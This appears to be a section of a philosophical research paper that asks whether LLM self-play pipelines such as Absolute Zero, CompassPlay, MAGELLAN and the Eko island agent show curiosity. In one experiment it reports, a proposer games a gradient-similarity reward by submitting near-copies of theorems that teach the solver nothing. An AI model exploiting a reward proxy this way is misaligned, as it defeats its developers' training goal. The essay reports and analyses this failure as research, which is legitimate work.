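Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, brings in something from outside. One model writes short Python programs, and a computer runs them to establish the right answers. The solver then has to work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself. The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer earns 1 − p for a problem that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. With eight attempts at each problem, the different scores would be:

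| Correct out of 8 | Learnability score p(1 − p) | PasoDoble's difficulty reward | Absolute Zero's proposer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.109 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | None |

Both proposers get the highest reward for problems that the solver can only just solve. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a 50% pass rate, and final accuracy fell by 2%. They also sampled 800 problems from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder.

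*CompassPlay* (2026) includes a rerun of Absolute Zero with a 7-billion-parameter model. Over three runs, average accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% on programming benchmarks and from 40.5% to 47.7% on mathematics, which the model had not practised. A single control run that rewarded only solving reached 55.0% and 48.0%. In this comparison, rewarding the proposer as well added about two points in programming and nothing in mathematics, although Chae and colleagues call the proposer the critical component. The control run still needed a proposer to supply problems, so the proposer may matter more for providing varied practice than for choosing problems the solver can learn from.

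It is also unclear how much the solver learns that is new. Chae and colleagues found that the trained model beat the original when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts the original did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Rewarding the proposer for moving the solver

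*CompassPlay* mainly aims to reward a proposer for how much its problems teach the solver, since equally hard problems can teach different amounts. To do this, it relies on *gradients*. A model's loss on a problem is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct solution. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that describes how changing the weights would change the loss. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient to reduce the loss.

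For each proposed problem, the software computes the solver's gradient g on a verified solution. It also computes a reference gradient r on 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never sees. If the solver took one small training step of size η on the proposed problem, its loss on the reference problems would fall by about

η (g · r)

where g · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

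reward = (g · r) / (|g| |r|)

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Only problems that the solver solves on some attempts but not others can earn a reward.

In a model with just two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has g · r = 3 and a cosine of 0.6. A problem with gradient (1, 0) has g · r = 1 and a cosine of 1. The first would lower the reference loss three times as much for the same step size, but the second earns the higher reward because the cosine ignores the amount of learning and measures only its direction. In a comparison with one run of each, the cosine still outperformed g · r by 2.3 points in programming and 3.0 in mathematics.

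The cosine reward led to an average accuracy of 58.4% in programming and 50.4% in mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the difficulty reward. Some of this lead came from extra computation, since a full run took 95 hours of processor time with the cosine reward and 71 with the difficulty reward. When both methods had used about 69 hours, the lead was only 1.0 points in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

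Selecting problems with this reward comes closer to seeking learning than selecting them with a difficulty reward. A question about a coin flip might earn a high difficulty reward indefinitely, but training on it wouldn't tend to improve the solver's mathematics. Still, the reward only predicts the effect of one small training step, and nothing checks whether the solver improved. The reward also doesn't necessarily shrink as the solver masters the reference problems, because the reference gradient gets shorter but its direction, and therefore the cosine, can stay the same. As with the difficulty reward, a problem stops earning a reward only because the solver starts to get it right every time.

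People also chose the 32 reference problems, and the proposer receives little reward for a problem that would teach the solver something unrelated to those problems. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms, this makes the reward more extrinsic than a difficulty reward, which depends only on the solver's results, whatever the subject. CompassPlay's proposer is therefore further from seeking learning for its own sake than a proposer rewarded for difficulty, even though it is closer to seeking learning.

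A 2026 method called SOAR rewards measured progress, as the robot's critic does. It trains temporary copies of the solver on groups of proposed problems, tests them on reference problems, and rewards each group by the gain in accuracy. *CompassPlay* reports a reimplementation in which every step needed 16 short training runs. Twenty steps took 109 hours, and the model finished less accurate than it started, at 42.2% in programming and 33.2% in mathematics. One run of an altered version of the method is weak evidence against rewarding measured progress, but its running time shows why engineers look for a substitute that needs less computation.

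The substitute reward went wrong in a second experiment, in which separate proposer and solver models worked on mathematical theorems. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the proof of that theorem supplied the reference gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem in the prompt, many with only the names changed. A renamed theorem has nearly the same proof, so its gradient matches well. The proposer was therefore rewarded, like the robot that opened and shut its eyes, even though the solver learned almost nothing.

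Multiplying the reward by a measure of how different the proposal was from the original kept copying below 0.5% in later rounds. With this change, the system proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the difficulty reward, though each method was run only once. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems, compared with 2,010 with the difficulty reward.

### What keeps self-play in touch with the facts

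Self-play can also fail completely. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the *gate*, which determines which proposed problems enter training, from the rewards, which shape how the model changes when it trains on them. They use one model with two prompts, one for writing Python programs and one for predicting what those programs will print. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and prints the same thing both times.

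A *grounded* solver earns reward when its answer matches the program's real output. An ungrounded solver earns reward for agreeing with the other attempts in its group of 16. The proposer always earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's pass rate. This rate is the share of the solver's answers that match the real output if the proposer is grounded, or the proposer's claimed output if it is not.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces a single whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the tiny language.

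| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7% | 18% |

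The model learned under every reward tested when the gate was on, but its Python accuracy collapsed under all of them when the gate was off. An ungrounded solver's attempts came to agree with one another whether or not they were right, which earned the highest possible reward. Grounded solvers failed in Python because training filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displayed a number. The tiny language doesn't allow such programs, so grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy there.

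A grounded proposer even made an ungrounded solver collapse faster. Pu and colleagues think this is because the proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver's attempts could agree more easily. Small errors in the gate did damage that was hard to see. When the gate admitted 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly changed. When it admitted 20% of them, test accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was 0.4%.

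Without the gate, an ungrounded system can look curious if we consider only its internal workings. It favours problems on which its answers don't match its own claims, its weights change, and the reward stops driving it once the answers agree. But it ends up knowing less than it did at the start, which on Whitcomb's view would not satisfy curiosity. A Python interpreter prevents this collapse by running each program twice. The interpreter is not part of the shared weights, so if anything in this system is curious, it has to include more than the model.

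Chen's arithmetic runs had no such gate, but the model still improved. Earlier work discussed by Pu and colleagues suggests a likely reason: rewarding agreement among a model's answers is useful when the model already tends to be more confident in correct answers. Chen's model began with 79% accuracy on multiplication, so its most common answer was probably correct most of the time.

A strict gate doesn't keep the proposer producing new problems either. Late in training, fewer than 1% of its proposals entered the pool, and the model's progress stalled after about 440 steps, once it had learned what it could from the existing problems.

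### Shared weights and feedback

The best argument for treating a selector and learner with shared weights as one system is that engineers can't delete the selector and keep the learner. Practice at solving also changes how the model proposes, even when nothing rewards the proposing. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents this transfer as a key advantage of OPT-Zero, a system for planning problems such as finding the cheapest way to supply several shops. When proposing, the model writes a problem in words, along with the equations and code that solve it. When solving, it has to reconstruct the equations and code from the words alone. Writing a sound problem is therefore practice for solving one, and the finished model keeps both abilities.

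But the two prompts still have separate rewards. In Absolute Zero, a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875 and the solver an average of 0.125. Whenever a problem earns the proposer a reward, the two rewards add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Kenton and colleagues' test distinguishes agents by their goals, so under it a detailed model of the training would probably contain two agents. The model also behaves differently in the two roles. Chae and colleagues found that its output remained more varied when it was proposing than when it was solving.

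An interest-like functional state needs feedback between the selector and the learner, and shared weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Suppose engineers run two copies of a finished model, one writing problems and the other answering them, and never update the weights or pass on the results. The copies have identical weights, but what the solver can or can't do never affects the problems. In PasoDoble, the two sets of weights diverge during training, but the solver's results keep changing what the proposer writes, and the new problems keep changing the solver. Of these two systems, only PasoDoble has anything like an interest that follows what the learner can do.

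Shared weights make the selector and the learner harder to separate, which matters if being one system requires integration as well as feedback. But they are a poor guide to where one system ends and another begins. The same model may translate letters for one customer and check tax forms for another, and nobody would count the two jobs as one inquiry. A person who fails to answer a question can immediately use that failure to decide what to ask next, whereas in these self-play systems a failed attempt mostly just changes the proposer's weights slightly. Proposing and solving also remain two roles, each with its own prompt and reward. A tight feedback loop between separate models is a better reason to call them one system than shared weights with a loose loop.

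### An agent that predicts its own progress

The closest match to the curious robot is the language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), which learns to predict its own learning progress and uses those predictions to choose its goals. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who worked on the robot, is also a co-author of this paper.

The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a small text-based world. To grow a lion, it has to water a seed, give the grown plant to a baby herbivore, and give the grown herbivore to a baby lion. A goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, for instance because there was no water, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. An agent that picked goals at random would waste most of its time.

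The agent is a language model with 248 million parameters, and it learns by reinforcement learning. A second version of the same model reads a goal and predicts the agent's chance of success. The software trains this predictor on the agent's recent results and keeps older copies of it. Comparing the current copy with an old one gives an estimate of progress:

absolute learning progress = |predicted success now − predicted success earlier|

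If the current predictor gives a goal a 60% chance of success and the old one gave it 35%, progress is 0.25. The software picks goals in proportion to this number, so it rarely picks goals that the agent always or never achieves. Because progress is an absolute difference, the software also returns to goals that the agent is forgetting. At first the software picks every goal at random, and the random share then falls to a fifth, as in the 2004 version of the robot.

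The robot had to split its experience into regions before it could measure progress in each. MAGELLAN's predictor instead learns to group goals by their descriptions. If the agent succeeds in growing one plant, the predictor raises its estimates of the agent's success with similar plants, including ones the agent has never tried to grow. On new goals, the predictor's estimates differed from the agent's true success rate by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked every goal separately. Its largest average error was 0.30, on goals involving carnivores.

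Gaven and colleagues ran each method eight times, with 25,000 goals and 500,000 attempts per run. The agent with MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success on all four types of achievable goal. Neither random choice nor separate tracking did. A method that used groups defined by experts learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group. In another test, the researchers replaced every goal with a new one while the agent was making progress on carnivore goals. MAGELLAN rated the new ones about carnivores as promising, and the agent kept learning them.

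There is little reason to call the robot curious but not this agent. The agent estimates its progress, uses the estimate to choose what to practise, learns from a world that responds to its actions, and moves on when progress stops. Unlike the robot, it gets its list of goals from people, but it finds out for itself which ones are worth pursuing.

MAGELLAN also directly tests the effect of sharing weights between the progress predictor and the agent. Both start from the same frozen model, and training adds small sets of adjustable weights called adapters. With separate adapters, the agents learned every type of goal. With one shared set, they never mastered growing carnivores, and the predictor classed those goals as impossible. The system that most resembles the robot therefore worked better when its predictor and agent each had some weights of their own.

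The predictor is also still a removable part. Gaven and colleagues suggest that it could choose goals for any learner, including schoolchildren doing mathematics problems. The same question would then arise as with KidLearn, whether a child and a program can be one curious system.

### An agent that chooses activities and keeps notes

The selector and the learner are hardest to tell apart in a system that has no separate selector. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island and called the resulting agent Eko. The island has platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

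Thirteen agents each spent thirty hours on the island without a task or a score. Every hour, the software cleared the agent's working context and restored the island. The agent kept only its files, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The model's weights never changed, so anything an agent retained from one hour to the next had to be in its files.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures in cubes and bowled with the rock. They also ran experiments. One agent noticed that a cube thrown in mid-jump went unusually high and concluded that the cube picks up the thrower's velocity. It then threw a cube while falling, and as this explanation predicts, the cube peaked lower than one thrown from the ground.

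Cloos and colleagues then gave the thirteen agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen new agents whose memory files contained only instructions. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-cube towers, compared with two of the new ones. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new agents. Three experienced agents and more than half of the new ones failed to throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

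The researchers also edited the files. Throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent lost its notes on how to throw in mid-jump and needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. A third had wrongly recorded that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that note was removed. These results come close to the retention test of Amayuelas and colleagues, since skills survived the hourly resets but not the loss of the notes about them.

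The main runs included a file that described the agent as "naturally curious" and easily bored, so the agents might have been following instructions. Five further runs omitted this file and used a much shorter system prompt, and the range of activities was not clearly different. Those agents still had the instructions for keeping memory files, which include a suggestion to record hypotheses and what would confirm them. The curiosity file also wasn't enough to produce the behaviour, since five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had it and took up far fewer activities. The behaviour seems to depend more on the underlying model and its software than on being told to be curious.

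Of all these systems, Eko is the strongest case for a single bearer. The same model decides what to do, observes the result, records it and reads the record before deciding again. Its notes play the same role as Otto's notebook, and the model, unlike a simple filter, already pursues goals that the notes can serve. But it needed some help to keep going. The software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped, and in early trials without hourly resets, the agents became idle after a few hours.

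It is less clear that the prospect of learning guides what Eko does. Agent 12, in Cloos and colleagues' numbering, drew a figure in cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours. It chose each figure by checking its list of earlier ones for something missing, which favours novelty but leaves little to find out. The same agent had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and this false belief apparently ended its interest in climbing. It never set foot on a raised platform, though the other agents did so repeatedly.

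The memory edits could help test whether learning about the rock ended an agent's interest in it. Experimenters could erase what the agent had learned about the rock, leave its other notes alone and give it no task. If learning ended its interest, the agent should go back to experimenting with the rock more often than an identical agent with its notes intact.

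## Reasons to call nothing in the pipeline curious

A sceptic can accept everything about how selectors and learners fit together and still deny that any training pipeline is curious. There are four main arguments for this denial. Published versions of the first three concern chatbots and agents, so applying them to a problem selector takes an extra step. Some of the arguments would also exclude Sony's robot, and a sceptic who relies on those rejects the parity argument's first premise, that the robot has an interest-like state.

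### Whether learning matters to the system

The first argument comes from a debate about creativity. Brainard's *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, written in the summer of 2023, compares two carpenters who build dollhouses. One follows a plan from the library step by step and only wants to finish a commission. The other starts with a vague idea and works partly to see what she can make. Brainard argues that only the second carpenter is creative, because she is curious, meaning that she is motivated to pursue epistemic goods such as knowledge and understanding. Brainard thinks AI models lack this motivation, so they can create things without being creative.

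One could object that a model has preferences, which it gets from its programmers, from the authors of its training text and from the people who rate its answers. Brainard accepts that these preferences determine what the model does, but replies that they don't matter to the model. What the second carpenter learns matters to her. A model also learns, but it doesn't matter to the model whether it does. Applied to a training run, which Brainard doesn't discuss, the argument is:

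1. A curious system is motivated to gain knowledge.
2. A system has this motivation only if gaining the knowledge matters to it.
3. Whether the learner learns doesn't matter to the pipeline or to any part of it.
4. So neither the pipeline nor any part of it is curious.

If "matters" refers to a feeling, a functionalist will reject the second premise. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a very popular theory on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Feelings play no part in this theory. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour theories of the first kind. They argue that someone could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could plausibly tell that visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

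"Matters" could also be defined functionally: something matters to a system if the system gives up other things for it, tries another route when the first one fails, and stops when it succeeds. Nagel's monkeys, for example, gave up juice for information. On this reading the second premise is acceptable, and the third depends on the design. A selector that uses p(1 − p) keeps supplying problems the learner solves about half the time, even after the learner stops improving on them, so it doesn't try another route. A functionalist can therefore agree with Brainard about the basic pipeline, but for a different reason. A pipeline that keeps measuring progress does try another route.

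Brainard also uses a test from the philosopher Lani Watson. If a student claims to be curious about something in a lecture but turns down a free explanation afterwards, despite having nothing else to do, we should doubt the claim. Part of Brainard's evidence about ChatGPT is its statement that it has no preferences, but this is weak because developers can train a chatbot to say this.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In one set of everyday tasks, such as managing email, the help text listed a command that would return the whole solution. This text appeared in 97.5% of one model's attempts, but the model used the command in only 0.5%. In a set of computer-terminal tasks, agents came across a solution file in about 80% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37–50%.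 Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant things.

This resembles the student who turns down the explanation, but an agent might ignore a ready-made answer for other reasons, such as seeing its use as cheating. The neglect also varied with the settings. When one model had more room to reason, it used the file in 37% of terminal attempts, up from 11%. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have different rates.

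Brainard's claim that a model pursues nothing unless someone tells it to is harder to defend now. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each model had a memory store and a prompt saying that it had no task and could do what it wanted. In seven of the 18 runs, the agent started a project. One agent took a search method based on ant colonies and added a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote the code and found four bugs by working through it mentally. In the other 11 runs, the agents experimented on their own thinking or philosophised about their own nature.

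But the prompt also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to explore whatever it chose. Eko is better evidence because it took up a similar range of activities without the file that called it curious, although its software still prompted it to continue. Neither case shows that a training pipeline has motives, but both weaken the general claim that AI systems can't have any. Brainard limits that claim to the language models available to the public in 2023 and accepts that an artificial system might one day do what a brain does.

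*Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) lists Brainard among those who deny that AI can be creative. Its own view is that a system is creative if its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not by luck. A conscious intention is then one sign of this ability, not a requirement for it. One could similarly treat a felt motive as a sign of curiosity, but this is less convincing because curiosity seems to be a motive, not just something that motives are evidence of. A functionalist therefore has to make the stronger claim that being organised to seek out learning is itself the motive.

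### Learning that comes too late

The second argument concerns timing. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights only between attempts, so the learner can't update them in response to what it sees while working on a problem. They hold that curiosity operates when a system chooses an action, so an improvement must come in time to affect what the system does next. Earlier training may make a model's predictions more accurate, but it doesn't make the model revise those predictions in response to what it is seeing now.

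The answer depends on what counts as an action. The learner's actions are steps in a solution, while the pipeline's action is to give the learner a problem, and its observations are the marks. In Foster's version, the selector scores each new set of problems using attempts by the latest version of the learner, so the last update affects the next choice. The whole training run can then count as the episode, and the weights change during it.

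This fits Amayuelas and colleagues' example of a curious agent, which revises its hypotheses about a new material after each experiment and then chooses the next one. If an experiment took a day, nobody would require the agent to revise its hypotheses halfway through. They also accept weight changes as a form of learning, since one of their positive examples is SENSEI, which trains a model of its environment as it explores and seeks out situations where that model is uncertain. They object that ordinary fine-tuning separates training from use, but this counts only against calling the released model curious, not against calling the training run curious.

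The reply gets weaker as the delay grows. Suppose a selector picks 64 problems at once and the learner's weights change only after it has attempted all of them. The choice of the last problem then takes no account of what the learner gained from the first. Similarly, the Goldilocks system of Mahrooghi and colleagues accumulates changes over a batch before altering the learner, and it retrains the selector only after the learner has worked through a set number of questions. Its choices still follow the learner, though less closely. A preset schedule that engineers revise only once or twice in a run is more like a school syllabus.

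If the training run is the episode, the curious system no longer exists once the run ends. Engineers release the learner with its weights frozen and without the selector. The learner keeps what it learned but not the pipeline's interest, just as people can keep what they learned from an inquiry after losing interest in it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a similar point about free will, which would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it. We similarly say that a person, not a brain, has free will. Nor does the learner inherit the pipeline's curiosity just because it was once part of the pipeline.

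A lasting tendency might survive if the engineers save the learner, the selector and its records together, because the saved pipeline would resume its choices when restarted. The released copy of the learner would not keep the tendency, although its weights are identical. This is odd but not contradictory, since Otto and his twin also differ only in what lies outside them.

The released learner could itself have become curious during training, but its curiosity would be distinct from any curiosity of the pipeline and would need separate evidence. Some results from Engländer and colleagues are discouraging. They trained one copy of a model on successful attempts at the everyday tasks and another on successful attempts at a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on everyday tasks with planted solutions.

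| Trained on | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts | Used the planted solution in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 44.2% | 65.8% | 3.7% |
| Terminal tasks | 34.5% | 69.0% | 6.3% |

Narrow training made the model better at the tasks it had practised but even less likely to investigate what it found. With ten attempts at each task, it also solved slightly fewer of them than the other copy. This is only indirect evidence about pipelines, because both copies learned by imitating successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning with a problem selector. The learner of Tajwar and colleagues trained on games that reward good questions, and it kept asking good questions in new games. Training can therefore teach a learner to investigate, but training on half-solved mathematics problems gives it no obvious reason to learn to.

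### Loops that people designed

A sceptic can also argue that a pipeline isn't curious because people control how it learns. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ask what agents would need to keep improving themselves across many kinds of task. They compare such an agent to an athlete who takes up a new sport. The athlete notices that they have good endurance but poor agility, plans suitable drills, checks progress, and finds a coach when practising alone no longer helps. This process has three parts: knowing one's abilities and the task, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating the results.

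Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition *intrinsic* when the agent carries it out and *extrinsic* when a mechanism designed by people does. They use the distinction to explain why self-improvement stalls, not to define curiosity. A sceptic could adapt it to argue that a system whose learning is controlled from outside is no more curious than a pupil doing compulsory homework.

Liu and van der Schaar call an agent's metacognition intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, even if people built it to make them. Because this definition depends on who exercises control *during* learning, it doesn't exclude every agent merely because people programmed it.

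They apply this to STaR, a method for training a model to reason. The model starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems with answers but no worked reasoning. It attempts the problems and trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. It can also receive an answer as a hint and produce reasoning that leads to it. The model doesn't assess its own abilities, decide the order of the problems or monitor its progress, so its metacognition is mostly extrinsic.

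Voyager, which plays the building game Minecraft, has more control. It tracks what it can do and proposes its next task based on both exploration and whether it could learn the task. It did better this way than with a curriculum designed by experts. But it always learns by the same method, so Liu and van der Schaar consider it only partly intrinsic.

Whether a fixed filter is external depends on which system we call the agent, as Abel and colleagues would expect. If the agent is the learner, the filter is outside it and the pipeline is much like STaR. If the agent is the whole pipeline, the filter is part of it and does select what to practise, but it never checks whether its earlier selections helped. A trained proposer that shares weights with the solver, as in Absolute Zero, has a better claim to being called curious, because the model writes its own problems during training and its results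 change what it writes next. People still set its reward and learning method, so it is roughly comparable to Voyager.

But controlling one's learning isn't the same as being curious. Amayuelas and colleagues, for example, don't count Voyager as curious. This is compatible with what Liu and van der Schaar say, since an agent can plan its own practice for another reason, such as to collect more items in the game. A pupil can also be fascinated by an exercise that a teacher chose, so extrinsic control isn't enough to show that a pipeline isn't curious.

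Another reply is that if an outside origin ruled out curiosity, no animal would be curious. A rat finds unfamiliar corridors attractive because evolution gave it that tendency, not because it chose to. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system's basic goals as set by its designer, "whether this is a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature".

The same paper also requires agents to develop new goals while pursuing the ones they started with. An animal that watched others and learned to crack open one kind of object might start trying to open everything it finds. A fixed filter does not develop new goals. A trained proposer keeps inventing new problems, but always for the same reward, so it is unclear whether the problems count as new goals.

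The comparison with evolution works best for pipelines that run unattended. Evolution shaped the rat's tendencies before its birth and doesn't choose which corridor the rat enters, but engineers may change the set of problems or remeasure their difficulty partway through a run. The more they do this, the more they direct the learning. If a selector runs from start to finish without their help, the fact that they wrote its rule is no more a reason to deny its curiosity than evolution is a reason to deny the rat's.

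Liu and van der Schaar also give practical reasons to doubt fixed loops. A method that trains a model on its own correct reasoning may work for mathematics but fail for fine motor skills. A model that checks its own answers may become better at solving problems than at checking them, which gradually makes the loop less effective. A pipeline with either problem might keep selecting tasks after learning had stopped. That would be good evidence against an interest-like state, but the evidence would be the pipeline's behaviour, not who designed the loop.

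### Explaining selection without interest

The fourth argument is that curiosity explains nothing about a pipeline that the engineering doesn't already explain. Mahrooghi and colleagues select half-solved questions to avoid wasting attempts on groups with identical marks. In a test with their largest learner, the Goldilocks selector produced substantially fewer of these groups than random selection or a selector that predicted pass rates. If calling the pipeline curious about those questions adds no further prediction, we may as well drop the word, just as we don't describe a thermostat as liking 20 degrees.

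Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that philosophers such as Dennett count a system as having beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Without this condition, a thermometer might count as having them.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison quantitative. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by what it tries to optimise. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to calculate from a system's behaviour how likely it is to be a device or an agent.

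They illustrate the method with an object moving around a small grid, but it could also apply to a selector. Suppose the learner solves problem A half the time and never improves, but solves problem B a quarter of the time and is improving quickly. A device that usually picks the problem with the highest p(1 − p) might choose A 95% of the time. An agent that seeks problems the learner is learning from might choose A only 5% of the time. Each choice of A makes the device description 19 times more likely relative to the agent description, and three in a row make it 6,859 times more likely. Foster's filter would keep choosing A, so its behaviour is strong evidence against an interest in learning.

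A defender could instead say that the filter's goal is to find uncertain results, which would make it look like a perfectly good agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether optimal behaviour for some task can in principle distinguish agents from other systems. But giving the filter this goal doesn't help the case for curiosity, because the filter would seek uncertainty whether or not the learner could learn from it.

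List offers a better reply to the claim that a system is just a mechanism. A computer moves electricity through chips and also runs a word processor, and the first description doesn't make the second false. List argues that if we need to describe a system as an agent to explain it, that is evidence that it is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

List also explains how to tell which description identifies an action's cause. The cause is the state that makes the difference, meaning that the action would not happen without it and would still happen with it in similar circumstances. When someone raises an arm to vote, their intention to vote yes meets this condition, but the exact pattern of activity in their brain doesn't, because a slightly different pattern would have raised the arm too.

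In the basic pipeline, the selector's choice of a problem depends on the learner's mixed results, not its exact weights. The weights could change in countless ways without affecting the choice, provided the results stayed equally mixed. This justifies a higher-level description of the pipeline, but that description refers only to mixed results, as the engineers' explanation already does. If a selector measures progress, its choice depends on the learner's improvement, and it moves on when the improvement stops, even if the pass rate stays at one half. Selecting for improvement is much closer to an interest in learning.

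Explaining why something was built is also different from explaining how it behaves. Hunger evolved partly because animals that eat when they lack food avoid starving, but hunger still explains why a particular rat is looking for food. Similarly, engineers may add a selector to avoid wasted updates and end up with a pipeline that has an interest-like state. To show that it has one, we need predictions that don't already follow from the engineers' explanation.

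Losing interest after mastery isn't one of them, at least for Goldilocks, because both explanations predict that it will drop mastered questions.

A better test would adapt the one Amayuelas and colleagues suggest for whether a system acts in order to learn. The selector could choose between two half-solved problems, one on which the learner is improving and one on which it isn't. A selector that only avoids wasted groups has no reason to prefer either, whereas one interested in learning should choose the first. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that real training data contain such pairs. Foster's filter scores both problems equally, while a selector that measures progress chooses the first.

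Another test would be to add programming problems to a run that has so far used only mathematics. A fixed filter would work immediately, because it uses only the marks. A trained selector might choose badly at first, because it has learned to judge mathematics questions by their wording. If the pipeline had a general interest in what the learner could learn, it should soon choose more of the kinds of programming problems on which the learner was improving and fewer of those on which it was stuck. Mahrooghi and colleagues have not tested their selector outside mathematics. The closest result is from MAGELLAN, which identified promising goals after researchers replaced its whole list, although the new goals belonged to the same small world.

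A sceptic could still describe a progress-measuring selector as a device that picks the largest recent gain, but the same description fits Sony's robot and would probably fit the rat if we knew enough about its brain. Calling all three interested is useful because it predicts that each will leave an activity once it has nothing more to learn there, which isn't obvious from their separate mechanisms. That prediction fails for a pipeline that uses only p(1 − p), so the sceptic is right that calling such a pipeline interested adds nothing.
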